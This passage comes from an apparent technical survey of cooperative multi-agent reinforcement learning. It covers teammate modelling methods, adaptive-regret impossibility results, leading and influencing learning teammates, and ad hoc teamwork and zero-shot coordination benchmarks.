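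The training targets for these predictions come from records of the partner's actions and positions. The location target mixes the partner's true position with the area it could have reached since the ego agent last saw it, which discourages the network from becoming overconfident. The policy also receives a measure of uncertainty in the current location estimate.

PIP uses another encoder and decoder to generate training partners. The encoder compresses a partner's recorded behaviour into a vector, and the decoder turns a vector into a policy, so sampling new vectors produces new partners. Different behaviours can look the same in a limited view, so Yang and colleagues first trained a "teacher" encoder on the combined views of both agents. They then trained a "student" encoder, which receives only one agent's view, to produce similar vectors.

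The main test was Burrito-PO, a cooking game in which each agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares around it. The table gives average scores with 12 partners the ego agent had not trained with.

| Kitchen layout | PIP | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 | 165.5 |
| Hallway | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| Forced coordination | 25.4 | 24.0 |
| Ring | 125.8 | 77.3 |

The lead in the forced-coordination layout is well within the margin of error. The ring may suit PIP because the partner has to follow a narrow loop, so its position is easier to infer. PIP also outscored two competing methods in Overcooked with a 5 × 5 view (402 against 350 for the better of them) and in a mining game from the Melting Pot collection (214 against 171). The mining test used only three partners. Yang and colleagues trained a separate agent for every layout and game, so only the partners were new in these tests.

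In an open-kitchen test of what each part of PIP contributed, adding the predictions about the partner raised the score from 163 to 183 when the ego agent trained with ordinary generated partners, and from 182 to 249 when it trained with partners from the improved generator. The gain from the teammate model was about three times as large with the better training partners.

When Yang and colleagues switched off the signal from the predictions in a trained agent, its score fell most with partners that spent the most time out of view. The signal had little effect on the agent's actions while the partner was visible.

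In another test, 66 people each played Burrito-PO with PIP and two of the other agents, in random order. They scored highest with PIP, ranked it first most often for ease of cooperation, and rated it highest in all six survey categories.

*Dreaming Of Others* proposes representing the teammate within a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop so that an agent can train on imagined experience. The ego agent could practise with many imagined partners by sampling different values for the part of the latent representation that describes the teammate. The paper outlines tests in Overcooked, Melting Pot and some simpler games but reports no experiments.

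The teammate part may be hard to separate cleanly from the environment part. The environment part has to reconstruct what the ego agent sees, which usually includes the teammate when it is in view, so it will also need some information about the teammate.

### Where the training teammates come from

All the tested methods learn from a population of training teammates. LIAM used ten policies per game, and each MeLIBA test used three hand-written agents. Some of GPL's teammates followed simple rules, and others used trained policies. PIP can generate as many partners as needed, but its generator learns from an existing population. The latent representation captures differences that help predict these teammates, and training does not require it to capture any others.

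The teammates' policies also usually stay fixed within an episode. LIAM draws one policy at the start, and GPL assumes that a teammate keeps its type from arrival to departure. MeLIBA's teammates can react to earlier events in the current episode, but they carry no memory of them into the next. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025), however, adapts LIAM to teams in which every agent learns, and *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) has the ego agent simulate how the other agent will improve its policy.

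### Why good predictions may not lead to good choices

Suppose the left-right game has three equally common teammates, which go left with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the encoder can separate them into only two groups. Its predictions are most accurate if it groups 0.2 with 0.5, because those two teammates are the most alike. But the ego agent should go right with the first teammate and left with the other two, so this grouping limits its average reward to 5.6 per round. Grouping 0.5 with 0.9 makes the predictions worse but lets the ego agent average about 6.3, the same as if it could identify each teammate exactly.

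A real latent representation can encode more than one distinction between teammates, but training still favours those that most reduce prediction error. LIAM, MeLIBA and PIP all prevent the reward signal from updating the encoder directly, so the reward can't correct an encoder that captures unhelpful distinctions.

A policy may fail to use information about its teammate even when that information is available. GPL's results show this most directly, since the same teammate model helped far more when its predictions weighted the action values than when they were only an extra input. In the treasure hunt, Zintgraf and colleagues could partly recover the teammate's type from the memory of a recurrent agent that had no modelling part, and they suggest that the agent may not have learned to use this information. It probably used some, because it earned much more reward than the agent that couldn't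 adapt.

The benefit can also depend on the rest of the network. He and colleagues tested DRON in a simple soccer game against an opponent that played either offensively or defensively. Training DRON to also predict the opponent's next action raised the average reward from 0.660 to 0.672 in one version of the network but lowered it from 0.675 to 0.664 in another.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that what is worth predicting depends on the task. In rock-paper-scissors it is the other player's next move, while in chess it is also how the board will look later. Their method, MIX, trains separate encoders to predict the other agents' actions, their observations, future states and the ego agent's own future rewards. Another network, trained to maximize reward, learns how much weight to give each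 encoder's output. They report that MIX matched or exceeded earlier methods, although most of their test games were competitive.

Predicting the ego agent's own rewards seems the most direct way to keep only the teammate information that matters for its choices, but it earns those rewards with its current policy, and they may not show what another policy would earn. With the copying teammate, for example, an ego agent that always goes right can predict its rewards perfectly without ever discovering the better convention.

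## What do these methods assume about a teammate's stability, and what if it learns too?

Most of the encoders in the previous section learned from teammates whose policies stayed fixed for a whole episode. Every prediction method needs some assumption like this, because a teammate's past behaviour is evidence of its future behaviour only if the two are connected. Albrecht and Stone report that early modelling methods assumed fixed behaviour because tracking and predicting changes adds complexity. Later methods allow for more adaptation, but according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), research on ad hoc teamwork still mostly uses teammates that follow simple rules or policies that have finished training.

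The table orders the possible assumptions from the strongest to the weakest.

| Assumption about the teammate | Example method | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| It draws its actions from the same probabilities for ever | Fictitious play | After a change, old counts keep the prediction wrong |
| Its policy is fixed within an episode | LIAM | The teammate changes midway, and the history mixes old and new behaviour |
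| It switches policy occasionally | Bayesian updating that allows for switches | It switches again before the ego agent has recognised the last change |
| It drifts slowly, whatever the ego agent does | Counting only recent actions | The ego agent's own behaviour causes the change |
| It responds to the last $k$ actions | Planning a sequence of actions that leads it | It remembers further back, or $k$ is too large to plan with |
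| It learns by a known rule | Anticipating its next learning step | It learns by another rule |
| It adapts rationally, given its beliefs | Rational learning | The ego agent's prior leaves out those beliefs |
| None | None | Every algorithm fails with some teammate |

The order is rough because some assumptions overlap. The copying teammate, for instance, responds to the last action but is also stationary. Even a learning teammate can be described as following a single fixed rule if that rule takes everything since learning began as input. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that a learner is in effect a policy with unlimited memory. The practical difference between the assumptions is how much of the past the ego agent has to take into account.

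### Adaptive regret

Could an ego agent do without any of these assumptions? Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, studied two agents that repeat a game for ever. The ego agent knows the rewards but not its teammate's policy. Let $V(\pi,\phi)$ be the long-run average reward when the ego agent follows $\pi$ and the teammate follows $\phi$, and let $E$ be a set of simple alternatives, such as always playing the same action. The ego agent's adaptive regret is

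$$\max_{e\in E}V(e,\phi)-V(\pi,\phi).$$

This is how much more the ego agent would have earned per round by following the best alternative from the start, with the teammate responding to that alternative. The more common measure, external regret, assumes that the teammate would have done exactly the same whatever the ego agent did. If $a_n$ and $b_n$ are the actions the two agents took in round $n$, external regret after $s$ rounds is

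$$\max_{e\in E}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{s}\sum_{n=1}^{s}\big(R(e,b_n)-R(a_n,b_n)\big)\Big].$$

External regret can be zero when adaptive regret is not. Suppose the ego agent in the left-right game always goes right, and its teammate copies its last move. They earn 6 a round. The teammate's recorded moves are all to the right, and going left against them would have earned 0, so the ego agent has no external regret. But if it had always gone left, the teammate would have followed and the pair would have earned 10 a round, so its adaptive regret is 4 a round.

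Zero adaptive regret is sometimes impossible to achieve, as in the following game, where the ego agent picks the row and the teammate picks the column.

| | Teammate plays first | Teammate plays second | Teammate plays third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays first** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Ego agent plays second** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible teammate plays its first action as long as the ego agent does the same, but switches permanently to its third if the ego agent ever plays its second. Another plays its second action until the ego agent plays its first, then plays its third forever. Game theorists call such policies grim triggers.

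With either teammate, the ego agent could average 2 if it knew which one it had. But it must choose the first of its two actions before it has seen anything, and the wrong choice limits it to an average of 1. Its best strategy is to toss a coin and then stick to the action it picked, which gives an expected average of 1.5 with either teammate. Its adaptive regret is then 0.5, and learning cannot reduce it.

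Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such unforgiving policies may seem unrealistic in a cooperative setting, but note that a teammate might reasonably fall back on a safe action when its partner does something unexpected early on.

### Flexible and open-ended teammates

One response is to consider only teammates with whom the ego agent can recover from early mistakes. The strictest version of this condition is flexibility. A teammate is flexible if each alternative $e$ has a fixed long-run value $\mu_e$ that the ego agent can estimate by trying $e$ for a while, whatever has happened before. Formally, after any history, the average reward from $s$ rounds of $e$ must be within $cs^{-r}$ of $\mu_e$ in expectation, where $c$ and $r$ are the same for all histories and $r > 1/4$.

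With a flexible teammate, some fixed test length is therefore always long enough. In this case, de Farias and Megiddo's strategic experts algorithm, which tries each alternative for a stretch and compares their average rewards, guarantees that the ego agent has no adaptive regret. Similar guarantees are possible with teammates that respond only to the last $k$ actions.

Many ordinary learning algorithms aren't flexible. Suppose the teammate in the game above uses fictitious play, so it responds to the frequencies of the ego agent's past actions. If the ego agent has played its first action for $n$ rounds, it must play its second for more than $n$ rounds before the teammate switches to its own second action. After 1,000 rounds of the first action, a 500-round test of the second earns nothing, although the second action's long-run value is 2. After a million rounds, a 500,000-round test would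 be just as misleading.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore introduce a weaker condition. A teammate is open-ended if, after any history, committing to $e$ forever yields the same long-run average $\mu_e$. Earlier play cannot change this average, but its effects may take arbitrarily long to fade. They prove that fictitious play is open-ended with respect to fixed actions in every fully cooperative repeated game with finitely many actions.

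### The impossibility theorem

Their main theorem shows that this kind of forgiveness isn't enough. For any $N\ge 3$, there is a game with $N$ actions for each agent and rewards between 0 and 1 in which every learning algorithm does badly with some open-ended teammate. For any $d$ between 0 and $(N-2)/N$, one can construct such a teammate so that the algorithm's adaptive regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N}-d\right]^2.$$

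Since $d$ can be as small as one likes, the bound approaches 1/18 (about 0.06) for three actions and 0.32 for ten. As the number of actions grows, this limit approaches one half.

The proof uses a simple coordination game in which the agents earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Loftin and Oliehoek pick the teammate after fixing the algorithm, so each algorithm has its own bad teammate. The construction depends on whether the ego agent's behavior ever stabilizes.

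Suppose first that the ego agent always commits to one action eventually. The teammate acts at random until a time by which the ego agent has almost certainly committed. Of the $N$ available actions, there is at least one that the ego agent commits to with probability $1/N$ or less. After that time, the teammate matches the ego agent only if the ego agent has just played that action, and otherwise keeps acting at random. Always playing that action would earn an average of 1, but the ego agent has most likely committed to a different one, which earns an average of $1/N$, and no longer tries the others.

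Suppose the ego agent never stops trying different actions. Each time it switches to an action, the teammate works out how long the ego agent is likely to stay with it, acts at random for at least that long, and only then starts to match. The ego agent nearly always switches again before the matching starts, so it sees almost only random behaviour and its average reward is about $1/N$. If it had stuck with any one action forever, the teammate would eventually have matched it and the average reward would have been 1.

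An algorithm could also leave it to chance whether it ever settles. If $\gamma$ is the probability that it keeps switching when its teammate acts at random, the first kind of teammate forces a regret of about $(N-2)/N-\gamma$ and the second about $\gamma(N-1)/N$. A higher $\gamma$ lowers the first and raises the second, so the designer can't make both small. (For three actions, the larger of the two is always at least about 0.13. The 1/18 in the theorem is lower because Loftin and Oliehoek simplify the formula.)

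The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all forgiving teammates, even when the ego agent knows the rewards. But the ego agent could still succeed with many of them. If it knew its teammate used fictitious play, for example, it could make each test long enough to outweigh the history so far. The teammates in the proof act at random for long stretches, timed to defeat one particular algorithm. A partner that wanted the shared reward would have no reason to do this, and the theorem doesn't establish how common such teammates are.

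The bound is also vacuous for games where each player has two actions, such as the left-right game. If an algorithm may or may not settle, the predictions that its bad teammate needs may be uncomputable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm can avoid adaptive regret with every computable open-ended teammate.

### Rational learning and its circularity

Perhaps the ego agent should assume only that its teammate is sensible. Kalai and Lehrer's theory of rational learning is the classic version of this idea. Each agent starts with a prior over the other's possible policies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to its beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that two such agents eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game if each gives the other's actual policy a nonzero prior probability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement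 Learning* (2016) calls this condition a grain of truth.

The condition is stronger than it sounds because it is circular when both agents learn. The teammate's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the ego agent, so the ego agent's prior has to cover those beliefs. The teammate's prior likewise has to cover the ego agent's beliefs, which include beliefs about the teammate.

In the left-right game, for example, suppose each agent believes that the other goes left with some fixed but unknown probability. Each then counts the other's past moves and responds to their frequencies, as in fictitious play, so neither agent's prior includes the rule the other is following. The designer can add this counting rule to both priors, but the best response to the enlarged prior is a new, more complicated rule, which might try to lead a counting teammate from right to left. The enlarged prior doesn't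 include that rule either, and adding it creates the same problem again.

Nachbar and, separately, Foster and Young proved impossibility theorems suggesting that no rich set of policies could satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless gives a formal solution. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds a large class of policies for which Bayesian agents can meet the condition. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the class need not contain the deterministic versions of the best responses. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), any solution needs a fixed point, which is a set of hypotheses rich enough to contain the best agents that one can define over it.

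These results show that agents can in principle model teammates that are also modelling them, but they don't provide a practical algorithm. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually stops changing, but no one can tell when it has stopped. The equilibrium may also be poor, as when both agents go right for ever.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two narrower notions of rational adaptation. Under the first, a teammate uses a complicated policy only if it expects that policy to do better than any simpler one. A teammate that is certain the ego agent will always play first would then have no reason to use a grim trigger, because always playing first is simpler and earns just as much. The second limits how deeply the teammate reasons, much like Vidal and Durfee's hierarchy. Level-0 teammates follow fixed policies, level-1 teammates adapt to fixed policies,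 and so on. They left finding an algorithm with a regret guarantee under either assumption to later research.

### Noticing that a teammate has changed

Practical methods assume more, and the simplest addition to a fixed-policy model is a small chance that the teammate switches policy. In the earlier example, a type A teammate goes left with probability 0.9 and a type B teammate with probability 0.3. After seeing 18 lefts and two rights, an ego agent is almost certain that its teammate is type A. If the teammate then changes to type B, an ego agent that uses ordinary Bayesian updating would have to see ten rights in a row before it went right itself, because the new evidence has to outweigh all the earlier evidence.

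Suppose the ego agent assumes a 1% chance that the teammate switches type before each round. Before each update, it moves 1% of each type's probability to the other type, so it never becomes too certain of either. The ego agent then changes its choice after the teammate goes right just four times in a row. This does little harm if the teammate never switches, because a type A teammate goes right four times in a row only once in 10,000 tries. It works poorly with a teammate that switches every few rounds, because the teammate changes policy again before the ego agent has enough evidence to recognise the current one.

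When a teammate changes gradually, the ego agent should instead forget old actions, for example by counting only the last 20. This makes its estimates more than twice as noisy as counting the last 100, but they keep up better with the change. If the probability of going left rises by 0.01 every round, the 20-round estimate lags by about 0.1 and the 100-round estimate by about 0.5, which makes the latter useless. The right amount of forgetting depends on how fast the teammate drifts, which the ego agent usually doesn't know.

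### Learning how a teammate changes between encounters

Both of these fixes treat change as something that just happens. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, instead assume that the other agent keeps one strategy during an encounter and then changes it in response to what happened. If $z^i$ summarises the other agent's strategy in encounter $i$ and $\tau^i$ is the ego agent's record of that encounter, the next strategy follows a rule

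$$z^{i+1}\sim f(\cdot\mid z^i,\tau^i).$$

The LILI method uses an encoder to predict the other agent's next strategy from the record of the last encounter. A decoder uses this prediction to reconstruct how the ego agent's situation changes next and what rewards it gets. LILI therefore needs no access to the other agent's strategy, even in training. Unlike LIAM, it also uses errors in estimating future reward to adjust the encoder.

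LILI's policy maximises reward over many encounters, which gives the ego agent a reason to influence the other agent. In one simulation, the ego agent had to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moved one way round if the ego agent had finished the last encounter inside the circle, and the other way if it had finished outside. A version of LILI that maximised reward only within the current encounter followed the target accurately. The full version sometimes deliberately stopped short of the target or overshot it, which kept the target close to the ego agent's starting point. An earlier method, LILAC, which assumes that strategies change independently of the ego agent, learned to play safe by moving to the centre.

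Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the ego agent had last blocked. An ego agent without a model of the striker blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91%. The ego agent received a bonus for blocks on the left, so it could earn more reward by drawing shots there. LILI got the striker to shoot left 41% of the time, compared with about a third for the version that didn't try to influence the striker. The maximum possible was 50%, because the striker never shot at the same place twice in a row.

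With a human expert, the version without influence blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for the ego agent without a model. The full version was too brittle to use with people because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when a person's shot was slightly off. Most of these results also involve opponents, and the other agents followed short, regular rules. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of predictable strategies can fail when the other agent is also a reinforcement learner.

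*RILI* (2022) also allows for changes in the rule by which a partner updates its strategy. After each interaction, there was a 1% chance that a partner with a different rule would take over, and the ego agent was never told. Summarising several past interactions rather than one let RILI influence these changing partners better than the other methods did. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) tries to reduce the need for tracking by training the ego agent to steer the other agent towards stable strategies. A stable teammate is easier to predict, but it may have settled on a suboptimal convention.

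### Leading a teammate to a better choice

If the ego agent knows exactly how its teammate responds, it can plan a full sequence of actions that leads to a better outcome. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, assume the teammate plays a best response to the ego agent's last $k$ actions. In their example, the agents have settled on both playing their first action, which earns 25.

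| | Teammate plays first | Teammate plays middle | Teammate plays last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays first** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ego agent plays middle** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Ego agent plays last** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

Suppose first that the teammate remembers only one action. The ego agent earns 25 in the first round and can then switch directly to its last action, earning 0 once and 40 in every later round. Or it can go through the middle action, earning 10, then 33, then 40 in every later round. Compared with earning 40 in every round, the direct route earns 55 less in total and the gradual route 52 less, so the gradual route is better.

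With a memory of three actions, the ego agent has to repeat itself before the teammate reacts. The direct route now costs 95 and the gradual one 96, which makes jumping slightly better. (Stone and colleagues give 106 for the gradual route, but they seem to have added the first round's reward of 25 instead of its cost of 15.)

Such detours can be the better route in other games too. Stone and colleagues generated random games and counted those in which, from at least one starting point, a gradual route was better than jumping. They found 44 among 1,000 games with three actions per agent, and 928 among 1,000 with ten.

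A teammate with limited memory can also be led to a new action in fewer rounds. If the teammate in the left-right game remembers the last ten actions, and all ten were "right", the ego agent has to go left alone four times before the teammate switches. Doing so is worthwhile if at least 11 rounds remain. With a fictitious-play teammate and 100 rounds of history, the ego agent had to go left alone for 61 rounds to produce the same change.

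*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves a general result that explains why limited memory helps. If the other players respond only to the last $k$ joint actions, the ego agent faces an ordinary decision problem in which those actions are the state, so it has a best response that needs to remember only those actions. However, the number of states grows exponentially with $k$. In half a minute on a laptop of the time, Stone and colleagues' program could solve games with 60 actions per agent if the teammate remembered one action, but only four actions per agent if it remembered five. They report that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely.

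Their method requires the ego agent to know the teammate's rule and memory length with certainty, and it assumes there is only one teammate to lead. Agmon and Stone (2012), in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, show that with two best-responding teammates, B and C, the best outcome may be unreachable. In their example, each of the three agents has two actions.

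| | C plays first | C plays second |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent first, B first** | 5 | 2 |
| **Ego agent first, B second** | 1 | 4 |
| **Ego agent second, B first** | 8 | 6 |
| **Ego agent second, B second** | 4 | 20 |

All three agents start with their first action. Whatever the ego agent does, B and C each do best by playing their first action as long as the other does. Neither switches, so the ego agent can raise the reward from 5 to 8 but never to 20. If the designer also controlled B, the ego agent and B could both play their second action, and C would then switch to its second action too.

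Agmon and Stone's algorithm builds a graph of which joint actions can follow which. It finds the reachable cycle with the highest average reward, then the path to that cycle that loses the least reward. When each teammate remembers only one round, the algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the reward table.

### Anticipating the teammate's learning step

A teammate trained by a policy gradient method adjusts its action probabilities a little after each batch of experience. Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, takes this coming adjustment into account. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be the numbers that determine the ego agent's and the teammate's policies, and $V$ and $V'$ their expected returns. An ordinary learner, which they call naive, moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises $V$ if $\theta'$ stays the same. A LOLA agent assumes that the teammate is about to take a naive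 step of size $\eta$, and adds a term for how its own policy affects that step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta}V+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta'}V)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta}\nabla_{\theta'}V'.$$

Here, $\delta$ is the size of the ego agent's own step. When the agents share a reward, $V$ and $V'$ are the same, and the extra term pushes the ego agent towards policies that make the teammate's next step more rewarding.

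This can decide which convention a pair learns. Suppose that in the left-right game the ego agent goes left with probability 0.43, its teammate goes left with probability 0.3, and both step sizes are 0.1. Because the teammate usually goes right, a naive ego agent moves towards right, and two naive learners settle on right permanently. But the teammate is about to move towards left, because the ego agent's probability of 0.43 is above the threshold of 0.375. For a LOLA agent, the extra term's pull of 1.41 towards left outweighs the pull of 1.2 towards right, so it moves towards left. The teammate follows, and the pair learns the better convention.

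Looking one step ahead doesn't help much once a pair has settled on the worse convention. If the ego agent goes left less than 37.5% of the time, the teammate's next learning step is towards right, and LOLA's extra term also pushes the ego agent towards right. Leading the teammate to the better convention would take many steps with lower reward, as in Stone and colleagues' game.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly in games where the agents' interests conflict. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two naive learners ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. The original method needs access to the other agent's parameters, although Foerster and colleagues also had some success estimating them from observed actions.

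LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to the other's shaping. As a result, LOLA agents can move away from outcomes where naive learners would stay.

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces Meta-MAPG, a method that chooses a starting policy that will do well over a series of updates by all the agents. It adds two terms to the ordinary policy gradient. The first accounts for how the starting policy affects the ego agent's own later policies, and the second for how it affects the other agents' later policies. An earlier method, Meta-PG, leaves out the second term. This omission is correct only if the other agents would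 learn the same things whatever the ego agent did. In a simple competitive game, Kim and colleagues show that it made the ego agent's results worse as training went on, while Meta-MAPG learned to win.

Kim and colleagues report that Meta-MAPG also adapted better than earlier methods to new learning agents in cooperative, competitive and mixed tasks. Training requires the other agents' parameters or an approximation of them, but afterwards the ego agent uses only its own observations and rewards. Meta-MAPG assumes that every agent learns by policy gradients, a restriction that Yu and colleagues criticise. Their method simulates several stages of the other agent's improvement and weights each stage by how well it fits that agent's recent actions.

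*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reinterprets Meta-MAPG as a way to choose between equilibria. In the left-right game with equal step sizes, naive learners learn to go left if their starting probabilities of going left add up to more than 0.75, and right if they add up to less. The LOLA example started just below this threshold, at 0.73, and the extra term moved the pair above it. For a cooperative team, the main benefit of modelling how a teammate learns may be crossing that threshold early in training.

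### Teammates that can follow some conventions but not others

An ego agent rarely knows a new teammate's learning rule, and may not even know whether the teammate can adapt. ConventionPlay, the 2026 method by Sriraman and colleagues, handles this uncertainty with a limited hierarchy like the one Loftin and Oliehoek suggested. Level-0 partners follow a single convention. Level-1 partners have learned to adapt to some conventions, but never all of them. The ego agent trains with both kinds, so it has to find out what each partner can do.

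The table shows scores in three tasks where some conventions were worth more than others. In the matching game, the agents had to choose the same action over 20 rounds. In the meeting task, they had to go to the same landmark out of six. In the building task, they had to settle on one of five ways to make an object.

| Task | Partners | ConventionPlay | Best of seven other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
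| Matching | One convention | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Matching | Adaptive | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting | One convention | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Meeting | Adaptive | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Building | One convention | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| Building | Adaptive | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The largest gain came in the building task, where the other agents often got stuck with adaptive partners because each waited for the other to commit. In the matching game, the agent that came second with adaptive partners scored 29.0 with partners that knew only one convention, much worse than ConventionPlay did with those partners.

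ConventionPlay benefits from testing its partner. When Sriraman and colleagues paired it with a partner fixed on the least valuable convention, it tried other actions for three to six rounds before adopting that convention, while most other agents adopted it within three. When they paired it with partners that stopped adapting after a set number of rounds, ConventionPlay did slightly worse than the best other method if the partner stopped early, but its advantage grew the longer the partner kept adapting.

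These partners adapt within an episode, but their networks have finished training, so they carry nothing over between episodes. ConventionPlay needs only a few rounds to test them because they respond quickly. After 100 rounds of going right, a fictitious-play teammate would not respond to six rounds of going left, and ConventionPlay could not distinguish it from a partner that could never change.

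## Why do agents trained together fail with teammates they have never met?

The agents in the previous section practised with teammates their designers had chosen. An agent that joins someone else's team hasn't practised with its new teammates. Even if the agent and its teammates are all good at the task, they can do very badly together.

### Ad hoc teamwork

Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, studied a robot soccer player that joined a team it did not know. The other players had their own skills, strategies and ways of coordinating, and the newcomer had a different playbook. It rated each of its plays over many games and predicted which roles its teammates would take. Bowling and McCracken reported some encouraging results.

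*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) poses the general challenge, now called ad hoc teamwork, of building a single agent that can work well with unknown teammates, provided that each of them can contribute. In its example, several people in a foreign park rush to help an injured cyclist. They share a goal, but nobody knows who has a phone, who can run fast or who speaks which language. Someone trained in first aid should examine the cyclist, unless one of the others is a doctor.

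They also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents, $a_0$ and $a_1$. It requires a set of tasks, a score for how well a team does each task, and a pool of competent teammates. A teammate is competent if, for every task, it belongs to some team from the pool whose expected score is at least $s_{\min}$. The procedure repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a random task, and a random team from the pool whose expected score on that task is at least $s_{\min}$.
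2. Remove one member of the team at random.
3. Put $a_0$ in the empty place and add the team's score to $a_0$'s total.
4. Do the same with $a_1$ and the same remaining teammates.

The candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate. Since the original team was competent, a low score suggests that the candidate worked badly with the others.

But the ranking depends on the pool. Suppose the task is the left-right game, $s_{\min}$ is 6, and the pool contains two agents that always go left and two that always go right. Half of the competent pairs go left, so a candidate that always goes left averages 5 and one that always goes right averages 3. If we add a third agent that always goes right, three of the four competent pairs go right. The ranking reverses, because the left-going candidate now averages 2.5 and the right-going one averages 4.5.

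Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list three assumptions that define the problem:

- **No prior coordination.** Nobody can assign roles or train the agents together beforehand, although the ego agent may have learned from earlier teammates.
- **No control over teammates.** The ego agent can influence what its teammates do, and they may even learn, but it can't change how they respond or learn.
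- **A common objective.** Teammates may also have goals of their own, as long as these don't conflict with the shared one. A soccer player with a bonus for scoring may dribble more than the others would like, but still wants the team to win.

Mirsky and colleagues divide the ego agent's work into four subtasks. It has to represent what it knows about the task and its likely teammates, model its current teammates, choose actions, and adapt when it learns something new.

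### Zero-shot coordination

In zero-shot coordination, separately trained agents with the same reward must coordinate when they first meet. Their designers can agree on a learning algorithm, but not on the policies it should produce. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers meeting in unfamiliar traffic situations.

Zero-shot coordination differs from ad hoc teamwork in two ways. In its pure form, it allows no learning after training and provides no data on the partner, whereas an ad hoc agent usually has time to learn about its teammates. But a zero-shot agent's partners are also designed to work with strangers, while an ad hoc agent may have to work with an old program whose author never expected it to have new teammates.

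Mirsky and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. This description doesn't quite fit, because agents in zero-shot coordination share an agreed algorithm, which is itself a form of prior coordination.

Researchers usually measure failure by the gap between self-play and cross-play. If $J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$ is the return when an agent from training run $i$ plays with one from run $j$, the gap over $S$ runs is

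$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i}J(\pi_i,\pi_i)-\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J(\pi_i,\pi_j).$$

Suppose five runs of the left-right game produce three pairs that go left and two that go right. The self-play average is 8.4 and the cross-play average is 3.6, a gap of 4.8. But a small gap is not enough for success. If all five runs produced pairs that go right, the gap would be zero, but every pair would earn 6 instead of 10.

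The ideal test would have several laboratories each write their own version of an algorithm, then pair the resulting agents. That takes a lot of work, so researchers usually run one version several times with different random seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut on one zero-shot algorithm, using 22 versions that differed in programming details and keeping the 11 that did well enough in self-play. In Yokai, a newer alternative to Hanabi as a test game, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The shortcut therefore seems sound for this algorithm, although versions written by separate laboratories might differ in more ways than these did.

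### How joint training causes the failure

Separate training runs can settle on different conventions, as in the left-right game. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving left or right. Robots from different runs therefore crash half the time.

Training for the highest score can even lead agents away from a convention that strangers could find. In a game that Hu and colleagues describe, two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers gives a reward of 1, and matching on the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together learn to use one of the nine because of the higher reward. But nothing distinguishes the nine from each other, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Two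 strangers who both chose the tenth lever would earn 0.9 every time.

A mismatch does less harm if the agents can recover from it, but training may not teach them how. In a repeated left-right game, an agent that expects its partner to go left could fail one round with a partner that goes right, and then switch. But if its training partner soon settled on left, the agent has almost no experience of a partner that keeps going right, and has had little reason to learn a good response. Its network will still choose an action, but it may choose a poor one.

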